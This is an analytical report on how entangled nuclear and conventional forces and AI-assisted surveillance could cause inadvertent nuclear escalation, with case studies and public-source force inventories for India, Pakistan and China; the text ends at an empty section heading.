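# AI-Enabled Surveillance, Entangled Nuclear and Conventional Forces, and Inadvertent Escalation

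## Inadvertent escalation, entangled forces and AI-enabled surveillance

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act crosses the other side's threshold and the side that acted did not expect it to. In nuclear strategy, the term usually refers to a conventional war that turns nuclear without either government planning it. One source of that danger is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share weapons, bases or support systems, or conventional forces threaten nuclear ones. Analysts first took the problem seriously in the 1980s, when they were concerned with a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Interest revived in the 2010s as conventional weapons gained range and accuracy. Armed forces have since added machine learning to the systems they use to search for targets and advise commanders.

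Suppose that two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one keeps hitting the other's airfields with missiles. A drone from the state under attack spots a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile and survives by moving and hiding. Software classifies the launcher as conventional, and an analyst agrees. The commander, who wants to stop the attacks on the airfields, orders a strike that destroys it, but the missile it carried was nuclear. The leaders who lost the launcher don't know that the commander thought it was conventional. They know only that the enemy has found and destroyed part of their nuclear force, and that it may attack the rest next.

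Intelligence services have made the mistake at the centre of this invented engagement. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. According to James Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, US intelligence saw the missiles but judged them conventional. The US military therefore seriously underestimated the island's defences in the invasion plans it drew up during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Acton calls mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one a false negative. A false positive is the reverse. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, and the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt.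 That belief helped bring about a US nuclear alert. The CIA began to back away from its conclusion almost at once, and Acton finds compelling evidence that the shipment never took place.

### Kinds of escalation

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) uses a RAND Corporation definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. One side can therefore escalate a conflict with a strike it considers routine, if the strike crosses a threshold that exists only in the other side's planning.

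The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes three kinds of escalation in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for instance because it is losing and hopes that a nuclear strike will end the war. It is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but fails to anticipate that its action will cross a threshold. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launch that nobody in authority ordered.

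The destroyed launcher is close to the border between inadvertent and accidental escalation. The strike looks like an accident because the commander was wrong about what the vehicle carried. But the commander had the authority to strike, the weapon hit the vehicle it was meant to hit, and Acton classes escalation from an unintended misidentification as inadvertent. The distinction matters in practice because locks on warheads and strict launch procedures guard against accidents, but not against an order that everyone carried out correctly. Johnson adds that a single episode can mix the categories. The launcher case would do so if the state that lost its missile then deliberately fired another.

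Deterrence explains why the loss of one missile could cause such alarm. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, which is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's military forces, here mainly its nuclear forces, and a fully successful counterforce campaign would eliminate its second-strike capability. Retaliation also depends on command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and direct forces. A government cannot use its surviving missiles if it cannot get orders to them. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike.

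Nuclear thresholds and reaction times differ between states. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first and keep part of their forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India have declared no-first-use policies, pledging to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. They typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which slows any response and leaves time to discover an error. But India and Pakistan are so close together that short missile flight times leave their leaders little time to decide.

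### Forms of entanglement

*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume written largely by Russian and Chinese specialists, describes three forms of entanglement. The most familiar is the dual-capable weapon, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. When Acton surveyed Chinese, Russian and US aircraft in 2020, all those with a nuclear mission also had a conventional one. Missiles that come in separate nuclear and conventional versions pose much the same problem if the versions look alike from above.

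Nuclear and conventional forces may also be based together. Russia keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as general-purpose ships and aircraft, so a raid on the conventional forces could unintentionally destroy nuclear ones. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, and Acton, Li and Zhao suggest in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that command and communication facilities may therefore be located together too. Assets that serve both nuclear and conventional operations are called dual-use, and they include bases, radars and communications as well as weapons.

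Some American analysts suspect China of mixing its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, so that fear of hitting a nuclear missile will protect the conventional ones. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter of the 2017 volume, deny that the mixing began this way, but they concede that China has since found it potentially useful as protection and is therefore reluctant to undo it. The Russian chapter attributes Russia's shared bases to cost savings and administrative convenience. A state can evidently entangle its forces for mundane reasons and later find a strategic reason to keep them entangled.

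The remaining form of entanglement, conventional threats to nuclear forces, does not require nuclear and conventional forces to share anything. A missile that carries only nuclear warheads, at a base that houses nothing else, is still entangled if a conventional weapon can destroy it or cut it off from its government. Precision munitions, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations have increased this exposure. Command and control is especially exposed. Acton (2018) argues in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* that the United States now relies on a few dual-use systems with less redundancy than before. US early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack and also cue defences against conventional ballistic missiles. An enemy that blinded the satellites solely to weaken those conventional defences would also blind the nuclear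 warning system, which Acton calls an incidental attack.

### Posen's argument

The political scientist Barry Posen gave the classic account of inadvertent escalation, first in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank, and then in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Posen studied the military competition in Europe in the 1980s and concluded that pressure to use nuclear weapons could arise as a by-product of conventional fighting, even if no one blundered or wanted a nuclear war.

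The argument begins with a conventional campaign that attacks air defences, airfields, radars and submarines because they matter to the conventional war. Some of them also protect, carry or direct nuclear weapons, so a successful campaign gradually weakens the enemy's nuclear force. Offensive war plans speed this up by sending forces early against targets deep in the enemy's territory or home waters. The fog of war, the confusion in gathering and passing on information during fighting, then hides each side's intentions from the other. Johnson, whose article extends Posen's framework to AI, names the security dilemma as a third cause alongside offensive doctrine and fog. In a security dilemma, measures that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Anti-submarine warfare illustrates all three causes. A navy that hunts attack submarines to protect its convoys uses the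 same ships, aircraft and sonar that it would use to hunt submarines carrying nuclear missiles, so the state losing submarines may have no way to tell which kind the navy is hunting.

Posen considered a range of responses by the threatened state, from a demonstrative or tactical use of nuclear weapons to full-scale exchanges against nuclear forces. He also saw the danger as extending beyond the superpowers, and rejected the optimistic view that small and medium nuclear powers can easily reach a stable balance.

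Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, examines whether physical damage to China's nuclear forces would matter more than its leaders' fears in a war over Taiwan. The analysis covers both the military threat that a US campaign would pose to China's retaliatory forces and the wartime conditions that might lead Chinese leaders to see that threat especially pessimistically. Talmadge finds that even the most aggressive US conventional operations would be unlikely to endanger China's intercontinental missiles directly, but treats what Chinese leaders would believe as decisive. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, praises the military analysis but points out that the evidence on beliefs is much thinner. It consists of views at least a decade old from the American and Chinese strategic communities, and does not show how the current leadership would interpret an attack. Evidence of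 that kind is hard to obtain for any nuclear-armed state.

Experts in Russia and China have generally worried less than Americans about inadvertent escalation. The Russian contribution to *Entanglement* reports a deep-rooted assumption in Moscow that a decision to use force, including nuclear force, would be rational and intended. Most Chinese experts trust their country's no-first-use pledge to prevent escalation, and some suspect that American talk of escalation risk serves to discredit China's military modernisation. Acton argues that disbelief in inadvertent escalation makes it more likely, because leaders who discount the risk take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst about ambiguous events in war.

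### Acton's three mechanisms

Posen's argument depends on the erosion of nuclear forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) kept that pathway, under its established name of crisis instability, and added two others that can operate even when a state does not fear losing its ability to retaliate.

Crisis instability starts with fear of being disarmed. In a conventional war with Russia, the United States might bomb Russian early-warning radars because they also track objects in space and could guide attacks on American satellites. Moscow would lose part of its warning system and could not be sure why. It might conclude that strikes on its nuclear forces would follow, and disperse its mobile missiles or put bombers on alert to protect them. Washington would then see Russian nuclear forces on the move and have to decide whether Russia was protecting them or preparing to attack.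 In an extreme case, Acton and colleagues suggest, Moscow might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

The real vulnerability of a nuclear force matters more in this mechanism than in the other two. A government that knows its force can survive has little reason to act early. Unfounded fear can still arise, as Talmadge's analysis of China implies, but reassurance or better information can correct it in a way that they can't correct a well-founded fear.

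Misinterpreted warning is a different mistake, in which a state takes a conventional attack on its early-warning system for preparation for a nuclear strike. For example, Russia might be firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe while American defences shoot them down. To get its missiles through, Russia attacks the US early-warning system that supports those defences. Acton points out that Washington might see this as an attempt to clear a path for limited nuclear strikes on the American homeland. The United States could make this error even with hundreds of weapons safe at sea, because the error requires just a belief that a nuclear attack is coming. Only the warning network has to be truly vulnerable, since otherwise there would be no damage to misread.

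Concern about the damage-limitation window could lead to escalation even if US leaders don't believe a nuclear attack is imminent. US strategy includes plans to limit the harm the country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear forces before they fire and intercepting what remains. Such operations would depend on surveillance good enough to locate mobile missiles. If China began to degrade American satellites during a conventional war, US leaders might worry that they would lose this option before the war turned nuclear. That worry would give them a motive to act before the window closed, perhaps by striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China that they had previously spared to keep the war limited.

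Readers took this last argument to imply that the United States could disarm China or Russia, and Acton later added a preface to correct them. Acton judges that damage limitation would almost certainly fail and that both countries would keep their second-strike capability. The mechanism still works because political leaders may not know how poor the option is and may be reluctant to give it up. It therefore depends on what a state believes about its own capability and doesn't require the other side's force to be vulnerable. It does require the state to plan for damage limitation, so an analyst has to establish that such planning exists before applying the idea beyond the United States.

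None of the three typically leads straight to a nuclear launch. Acton thinks threats, dispersal and wider conventional strikes are more likely responses, but notes that in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the United States explicitly threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if nuclear command and control were attacked. The Pentagon has also shown some awareness of the opposite problem, first acknowledging a risk in attacks on the command and control of China's conventional missile forces in its 2019 report on Chinese military power, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon Must Think Harder About Inadvertent Escalation* (2020).

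Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa (2021) reject this whole line of argument in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* They contend that theories of entanglement refer vaguely to pressures and spirals but ultimately rely on the idea of "use it or lose it", that a state will fire its nuclear weapons rather than see them destroyed. They call this a false dilemma, because leaders rarely if ever have only those two choices, and starting a nuclear war is a strange way to avoid the consequences of losing one. They also observe that states have used and threatened to use dual-capable systems for decades, in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the India–Pakistan rivalry, without any leader choosing nuclear escalation.

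The demand for a stated reason at each step is fair, and much of the literature does not meet it. This objection works best against the claim that a threatened state would launch at once. It is less persuasive against a sequence of dispersals, threats and counterstrikes in which each move looks defensible to the government making it. The absence of nuclear use in past conflicts is also weaker evidence against inadvertent escalation than it appears. Nuclear-armed states have seldom fought each other, and in the Gulf War only one side had nuclear weapons, so the record is compatible with a risk that is small in each crisis but still too large to accept.

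Most of this work concerns the United States, Russia and China. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) thought attacks on dual-use command and control would very likely carry the same risks between any pair of nuclear-armed states, but had not researched the other pairs and could not say how severe the risks were for them. Acton thought confusion over warheads before launch also extends to India and Pakistan, because even fairly basic surveillance can detect missiles and aircraft that stay deployed for days. In 2020, confusion after launch was a problem only in conflicts involving Russia or the United States, because only those two countries could order a nuclear reply before incoming warheads exploded.

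### Surveillance as a chain

AI affects these mechanisms through surveillance and targeting, which involve a sequence of tasks. Errors and improvements in one task carry over to the next.

Surveillance starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and listening posts, and from open sources such as commercial imagery. These sources produce more data than analysts can examine. Machine learning helps with detection, which means establishing that an object, such as a mobile launcher, is present at a place. A vision model trained on labelled pictures of launchers scans new images and scores each possible launcher, and its operators set the score that triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold finds more launchers, including camouflaged ones, but also causes more false alarms from objects such as fuel trucks.

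Discrimination is the task of determining what kind of object has been found, in this case nuclear or conventional. The difference may lie inside the missile or in the routines of the unit that operates it, and imagery reveals little about either. Small error rates also add up over a campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that each launcher labelled conventional has a 5 per cent chance of being nuclear, and that the errors are independent. A campaign that destroys twenty such launchers then has a 64 per cent chance of destroying at least one nuclear launcher (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), even though no single strike would have looked reckless.

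Fusion combines evidence from different sources. A radar track, a radio intercept and a photograph may together answer a question that none of them could answer alone, provided that they are independent. If an analyst used the photograph to label the radio signal, the software counts the photograph twice, and its confidence estimate rises without any new evidence.

The result reaches the commander through a decision-support system, software that fuses data and offers assessments, predictions or recommended actions. SIPRI distinguishes between descriptive systems, which organise sensor data, predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems, which propose a course of action. Even a descriptive system can influence its user through its layout and wording. Predictions are much more reliable when physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic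 missile, than when the system infers intentions from movements. Users at every stage are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Knowing how the system works only partly protects them, because they may lack the time to check its output.

Better surveillance can reduce or increase the risk of escalation. A system that reliably distinguished nuclear from conventional launchers would have spared the missile on the forest road. But an attacker could also use it to identify exactly which launchers to destroy in a disarming strike. SIPRI expects the large and varied arsenals of the technologically advanced powers to stay survivable in the near term, because an attacker that locates them still needs enough weapons to hit hardened and scattered targets. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

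A surveillance system's reputation can have some of the same effects as its actual performance. SIPRI considers the danger especially likely to grow if AI leads either its user or the adversary to believe that an attack would succeed. A state that overrates its opponent's surveillance may also disperse its launchers early without good reason. The surveillance network can itself become a target. If the same satellites guide conventional strikes and monitor nuclear launchers, the enemy has a conventional military reason to attack them, and their owner risks losing them by waiting.

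### Questions for an assessment

To judge a particular pair of states, an analyst has to answer five questions, and the order matters because each answer limits the next.

1. What is entangled? Leveringhaus lists the four groups of target in Talmadge's framework, which serve as a checklist: nuclear weapons and their components, the platforms that deliver them, conventional forces that support them, and information systems such as communications and surveillance.
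2. Can the opponent find it and hit it? A launcher that has driven off before the weapon arrives has survived, however clear the picture of it was.
3. Can the opponent identify it? If so, a strike on a nuclear launcher is a choice. If not, it is partly a matter of chance, and the number of strikes becomes as important as the quality of each identification.
4. How will the state under attack read the act? The answer depends on its doctrine, on which of its sensors still work and on what its leaders already believe about the attacker, and the public evidence is usually poorest here.
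5. Where does that reading lead? The analyst has to name the response that leaders would choose, whether dispersal, a threat, a conventional strike or nuclear use, explain why they would prefer it to waiting, and then ask how the original attacker would read it in turn.

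## Listing the dual-use forces of India, Pakistan and China

An inventory of entangled forces starts with weapons, because governments parade them and commercial satellites photograph them. It then covers the bases, radars and communications that support them. For each weapon, an analyst records its range, the warheads it can carry, who commands it, where it operates from, whether its warheads are stored separately, and how good the evidence is. Range determines whether the weapon is relevant to a given pair of states. Command and location show which conventional attacks might hit it. Storage determines whether a destroyed launcher could have been carrying a nuclear warhead.

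The overlap is growing. SIPRI (2026) counts it among the most destabilising developments in nuclear forces, alongside missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

The best public figures come from a small group at the Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write the nuclear chapter of SIPRI's yearbook and, with two colleagues, the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that covers one country at a time. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give estimates for January 2026 and describe their tables as summaries of the Notebook. Analysts should therefore treat a number that appears in both places as a single estimate.

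The group combines official statements, parades, news reports and satellite images, and checks them against private conversations with officials. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, warn that governments and think tanks often build on each other's estimates without readers noticing. They have more confidence in their figures for China than in those for India or Pakistan, where information is even scarcer. Their warhead numbers need particular care because, for most systems, they assume one warhead per nuclear launcher. In an entry of 24 launchers and 24 warheads, the warhead figure is therefore derived from the launcher estimate.

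### India

Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. They assign 164 of these to particular aircraft, missiles and submarines, and suggest that India may have produced the other 26 for additional missiles, including some close to entering service.

| Indian system | Launchers | Range (km) | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage 2000H aircraft | 32 | 1,850 | 32 |
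| Jaguar IS aircraft | 16 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Prithvi-II missile | 24 | 250–350 | 24 |
| Agni-I missile | 16 | over 700 | 16 |
| Agni-II missile | 16 | over 2,000 | 16 |
| Agni-III missile | 16 | over 3,200 | 16 |
| Agni-IV missile | 8 | over 3,500 | 8 |
| Agni-V missile | 8 | over 5,000 | 24 |
| K-15 submarine missile | 4 | 700 | 12 |

India's Mirage 2000 and Jaguar aircraft are the clearest case of entanglement. Both entered service in the 1980s, well before India's 1998 nuclear tests, and both still fly conventional missions. The Indian Air Force has about 46 Mirage 2000s and 86 Jaguars in all, so on these figures roughly seven in ten Mirages and one in five Jaguars have a nuclear role. An enemy that destroyed Mirages on the ground to win control of the air would almost certainly destroy part of India's nuclear delivery force too.

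Kristensen and Korda also judge several of India's missile types to be dual-capable, but the notes to their table don't name them. The ranges of Prithvi-II and Agni-I suit them mainly for use against Pakistan. The longer-range Agnis matter more for China, and SIPRI observed in its 2024 yearbook that India appeared to be putting more emphasis on deterring China as missiles that could reach the whole country became available. India could use Agni-P, which has a range of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, against either country. Kristensen and Korda tentatively expect it to enter service in 2027.

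Pralay, a newer ballistic missile with a range of about 500 kilometres, is not in their table of nuclear forces. The Indian Army plans to include it in an Integrated Rocket Force for conventional precision strikes. Its range falls between those of Prithvi-II and Agni-I, so India may soon have conventional and nuclear missiles with similar ranges under different commands.

India's control over nuclear use is fairly clear. According to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, a Nuclear Command Authority headed by the prime minister approves any use, and the Strategic Forces Command carries out the order.

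How India stores its warheads is less certain. Analysts long assumed that it kept them all apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda now see signs of change, because India has begun to put missiles in canisters (sealed tubes that protect them until launch) and to send submarines on deterrence patrols. They estimate that India may occasionally deploy about 12 warheads on one submarine. The magazine India's World stresses that they hedge this estimate heavily, and notes that India's Ministry of Defence has confirmed none of it.

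India's ballistic missile submarine fleet is growing. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) cites Indian media reports that the navy commissioned INS Aridhaman on 3 April 2026. The government has not formally announced the commissioning. These submarines are entangled more through the conventional anti-submarine operations that could threaten them than through their own weapons.

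### The dispute over BrahMos

India developed the BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with Russia and can fire it from land, ships and aircraft. India classifies the missile as conventional. Kristensen and Korda's table of Indian nuclear forces lists neither BrahMos nor the Su-30MKI fighter that carries its air-launched version. The India Notebook in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also describes the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 as an apparently conventional BrahMos.

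Zahir Kazmi, the arms control adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, argues the opposite in an article for Pakistan's Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS). Kazmi calls BrahMos inherently dual-capable because its payload capacity of 200 to 300 kilograms could fit a compact nuclear warhead. Kazmi adds that India has assigned its Strategic Forces Command at least 42 Su-30MKIs modified to carry the missile, and cites a 2024 Reuters report that India's Defence Ministry had bought "nuclear capable" BrahMos missiles for the navy.

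The payload argument is weak because it shows only that a small enough warhead would fit. India would still have to build that warhead, integrate it with the missile and train crews to handle it. The same reasoning would make almost any missile of this size dual-capable, including Pakistani ones. Kazmi also credits India with warheads of up to about 100 kilotons that weigh less than 300 kilograms, but Kristensen and Korda put the yield of India's 1998 tests at no more than 12 kilotons and think later designs might reach 40.

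Independent confirmation would make the claim about the aircraft stronger evidence, because the Strategic Forces Command exists to deliver nuclear weapons. Even then, the fighters might use bombs for their nuclear role and BrahMos missiles for a conventional one. Kazmi concedes that no public evidence suggests the naval version of BrahMos carries nuclear warheads. Pakistan's concern has more support for future weapons, because Kristensen and Korda think the hypersonic cruise missiles India is developing may be dual-capable.

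On this evidence, an analyst should list BrahMos as conventional and note the dispute. A Pakistani commander who agreed with Kazmi would have to treat an approaching BrahMos as a possible nuclear attack, whatever warhead it carried. But an article by a government adviser also serves a diplomatic purpose, so it may not reflect what commanders would assume. Pakistan's conduct when India fired BrahMos missiles in May 2025 is better evidence.

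### Pakistan

Pakistan has about 170 warheads. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) believe that all of Pakistan's nuclear launchers are dual-capable, which makes its weapons more thoroughly entangled than India's or China's. The launcher numbers and ranges below come from Kristensen and Korda, who assume one warhead per launcher. The locations come from the Notebook, and most are tentative.

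| Pakistani system | Launchers | Range (km) | Possible locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage III and V aircraft | 36 | 2,100 | Masroor and Rafiqui air bases |
| Nasr missile | 24 | 70 | Gujranwala, Okara, Pano Aqil |
| Abdali missile | 10 | 200 | – |
| Ghaznavi missile | 16 | 300 | Near the Indian border |
| Babur and Babur-1A cruise missiles | 12 | 350–450 | Near the Indian border |
| Shaheen-I and IA missiles | 16 | 750–900 | Gujranwala, Okara, Pano Aqil |
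| Ghauri missile | 24 | 1,250 | Sargodha, Khuzdar |
| Shaheen-II missile | 24 | 2,000 | Inland, including Dera Ghazi Khan |

Some of the ranges are disputed. Pakistan declared a range of 450 kilometres for Abdali after a test in May 2025, and lists Shaheen-II at only 1,500 kilometres. Two longer-range missiles, Shaheen-III and the multiple-warhead Ababeel, are still in development, as is Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile.

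Pakistan's Nasr is an example of a full entry. It is a short-range ballistic missile on a mobile four-tube launcher, and Pakistan says it carries nuclear warheads. Its 70-kilometre range is too short to reach strategic targets inside India, so Kristensen and colleagues conclude that Pakistan intends to use it on the battlefield against invading troops. US intelligence has listed it as deployed since 2013. It may be deployed at three garrisons, all of which may also house Shaheen-I. There is strong evidence that Nasr exists and works, but poor evidence of where it is on a given day. In a ground war it would have to move close to the fighting, within reach of Indian artillery and aircraft looking for conventional targets.

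Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, makes nuclear decisions. Under it, the Strategic Plans Division handles planning, budgets and storage and controls the movement of all nuclear forces. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic command. Kristensen and Korda believe that Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage away from the launchers. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the complex that builds the missiles, said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each weapon in three or four parts, each at a different location, and would assemble it only at the last moment. If that is still true, an Indian strike on a launcher in the opening hours of a war would be unlikely to hit a warhead. That protection would weaken once Pakistan began to assemble and disperse its weapons.

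The Pakistani air bases combine nuclear and conventional forces at known locations. Masroor, outside Karachi, has three Mirage squadrons and a possible weapons storage site five kilometres away. Rafiqui has two more squadrons. The Mirage V probably has a nuclear bombing role. Pakistan has used the Mirage III to test Ra'ad, a dual-capable cruise missile with a range of 350 kilometres, or 600 in its newer version. As of July 2025, Kristensen and colleagues had found no evidence that Ra'ad was operational.

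Pakistan's other fighters are harder to classify. Photographs from 2023 show what looks like a Ra'ad on a JF-17, the fighter that is replacing the Mirages. Pakistan promised the United States not to modify its F-16s for nuclear weapons, but later reports suggested that it intended to. Kristensen and colleagues consider the evidence too uncertain to assign either aircraft a dedicated nuclear role, and leave the F-16 out of their count. An Indian planner could not rule out a nuclear role for the F-16s at Sargodha, since there is a weapons storage complex ten kilometres south of the base.

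The evidence on Pakistan's missile garrisons is less certain than the evidence on its air bases. Kristensen and colleagues describe eight or nine possible garrisons in one passage, but in another they say satellite images suggest at least six bases with a potential nuclear role. They find it especially hard to tell whether a Pakistani base serves conventional missions, nuclear missions or both. According to an earlier Federation of American Scientists survey, most launchers might have conventional assignments even at a base with a nuclear role.

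### Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command

In August 2025 Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a new Army Rocket Force Command. It is to operate conventional missiles, mainly the Fatah series, which range from the 140-kilometre Fatah-1 to the 750-kilometre Fatah-4. Kazmi presents the force as a concrete step against entanglement because it puts conventional missiles under their own command, clearly separate from nuclear command.

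With a separate chain of command, the officers who order conventional missile strikes would no longer be responsible for nuclear launchers, and an order to one force would be less likely to set the other in motion. But Kazmi works for the organisation that controls Pakistan's nuclear forces, and the article gives no evidence beyond the announcement and the force's stated purpose. Even under a formally separate command, conventional launchers could share garrisons, roads, workshops and communications with nuclear units. The Fatah missiles also have similar ranges to Ghaznavi, Babur and Shaheen-I, so they may well operate in the same border districts.

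The new command also leaves the older problem in place, because it takes charge of missiles that were already conventional, and the announcement does not end the conventional role of missiles in the strategic forces. Kazmi maintains that Pakistan has stated clearly which missiles are nuclear, but Pakistan's military said after a 2013 test that Abdali "carries nuclear as well as conventional warheads", and it describes Ghaznavi as able to deliver several types of warhead. An Indian analyst can learn from these statements which types of missile might be nuclear, but not which individual launchers are.

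### China

China has about 620 warheads. Its most entangled weapon is the DF-26, a dual-capable intermediate-range ballistic missile. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it appears to have completely replaced the medium-range DF-21 in the nuclear role, so an analyst can provisionally list any remaining DF-21s as conventional. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has 300 DF-26 launchers, a third of which have a nuclear role, with about 100 warheads in total. China also seems to be fielding a new conventional anti-ship version of the DF-26.

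The one-third estimate covers China's whole DF-26 force, so an attacker's chance of hitting nuclear launchers depends on how China distributes the nuclear role. Suppose an enemy destroys five DF-26 launchers without knowing their role. If China has spread the nuclear role evenly across the force, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the five had it (1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87). If China concentrates the role in certain brigades and all five launchers come from the same brigade, either none or all of them had it, so the strike could leave China's deterrent unharmed or attack it directly.

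The organisation of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, adds to the uncertainty. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 missile brigades, of which about 34 have nuclear-capable launchers or will soon receive them. A brigade with such launchers does not necessarily have nuclear warheads assigned to it. DF-26 brigades are the most likely to train for both nuclear and conventional missions, because the same launcher can be used for either. Six regional bases each control six to eight brigades.

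Each regional base also has a unit that stores and transports nuclear warheads for its brigades, and a logistics regiment that may deliver the warheads by rail and road. If that regiment also supplies the conventional brigades, an attack on its trains or depots would slow both nuclear and conventional forces. A separate base manages the central stockpile, which China keeps in a hardened facility in the Qinling mountains.

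Kristensen and colleagues think nearly all Chinese warheads are stored away from their launchers, though a small number may go out with missiles during exercises or on submarines. They doubt the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times, because President Xi Jinping has purged senior officers, including the Rocket Force's leaders. Orders for nuclear use come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads.

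Several of these forces can reach India. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives the DF-26 a range of 4,000 kilometres, while Kristensen and Korda say only that it exceeds 3,000. At either range, the missile could hit Delhi from much of western China, and at the longer range it could also hit southern India. China also has 20 H-6N bombers with a nuclear role, which belong to a family of conventional bombers, and six submarines whose missiles could hit India from waters near China. Its intercontinental missiles could presumably hit India too, but they are less entangled because their main task is to deter the United States with nuclear weapons.

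No public estimate shows how many Chinese warheads are meant for India. The 100 or so warheads on regional missiles must also cover other targets around China, including American bases. An Indian planner who saw DF-26 launchers moving would not know whether they had a nuclear role, and might not know whether India was the target.

### Radars, satellites and communications

Public estimates of nuclear forces focus on warheads and delivery systems. To include the supporting systems, an analyst has to ask which sensors would first detect a nuclear attack, which communication links would carry the order to retaliate, and whether fighting a conventional war also depends on those sensors and links.

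China's sensors include early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues cite a Pentagon estimate that China probably had five by early 2025, along with ground-based and airborne warning systems. They add that China may later use the network for missile defence, which would give an opponent a reason to attack it in a conventional war, as with the American satellites.

India and Pakistan are so close together that both probably rely heavily on air-defence sensors for warning of a nuclear attack. Pakistan has nine Saab 2000 airborne radar aircraft, which guide its fighters in conventional air combat. They are also well placed to detect low-flying cruise missiles, which ground radars detect late. Shooting down one of these aircraft would be normal in an air war, but it would also weaken Pakistan's ability to detect a possible nuclear attack. India would face the same problem if it lost radars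 from its Russian-made S-400 air-defence batteries, which it divides between its Pakistani and Chinese fronts. Pakistan's armed forces also depend on China's BeiDou satellite navigation system. If Pakistan's nuclear units use it too, Indian jamming could affect both conventional and nuclear forces, and would interfere with a service that belongs to a third nuclear-armed state.

Communications are harder to trace. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division has its own systems for sending nuclear orders, which suggests some separation from the rest of the military. But such systems can still share cables, buildings or power supplies with conventional forces. In China, the headquarters of bases with both nuclear and conventional brigades are probably dual-use, even if the brigades receive their orders over separate links.

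Conventional and nuclear forces may also come to depend on the same software. Kristensen and Korda conclude that machine learning is already used in many nuclear command and control systems, and assume that its main uses are maintenance, training and routine monitoring of forces. If one program tracked the readiness of both conventional and nuclear units, a cyberattack on it could leave a government unable to determine the state of its nuclear deterrent.

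Open evidence is limited even for weapons. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, the underground tubes from which it can launch them. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and saw no widespread loading, but they accept that they could have missed it. If outsiders can miss the loading of a hundred large missiles at fixed sites, they have little hope of following warheads from a depot to mobile launchers. An analyst should leave such entries blank rather than enter a guess that will be taken as fact in later steps.

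### Why states mix their forces

The simplest motive for fielding dual-capable systems is cost. Kristensen and Korda note that one such system may be cheaper than separate conventional and nuclear ones. With the DF-26, for example, China can prepare 300 launchers for conventional war and give only a third of them a nuclear role, while using one missile design and one set of repair facilities. Pakistan, whose defence budget is about a ninth of India's, has even more reason to use each launcher for both roles.

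Much of the mixing also comes from habit and organisation. India and Pakistan both gave nuclear missions to fighter-bombers that their air forces already flew from existing bases. China put nuclear and conventional missiles under one service, and Chinese military writers refer to an "organic integration" of nuclear counterattack and conventional strike. According to the Chinese specialists, protection became a motive only later.

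Deliberate ambiguity is easiest to document in Pakistan. Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the Strategic Plans Division, has said that Pakistan developed Nasr to close off space for a limited Indian invasion. Nasr can do that only if Indian commanders expect to meet it on the battlefield, so its purpose requires exposing it to conventional fighting. Kazmi's article proposes that India and Pakistan stop using units under nuclear command for conventional operations, yet concludes that Pakistan needs to "maintain calibrated strategic ambiguity". These aims conflict because a credible pledge to stop would reduce that ambiguity.

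### The most entangled systems

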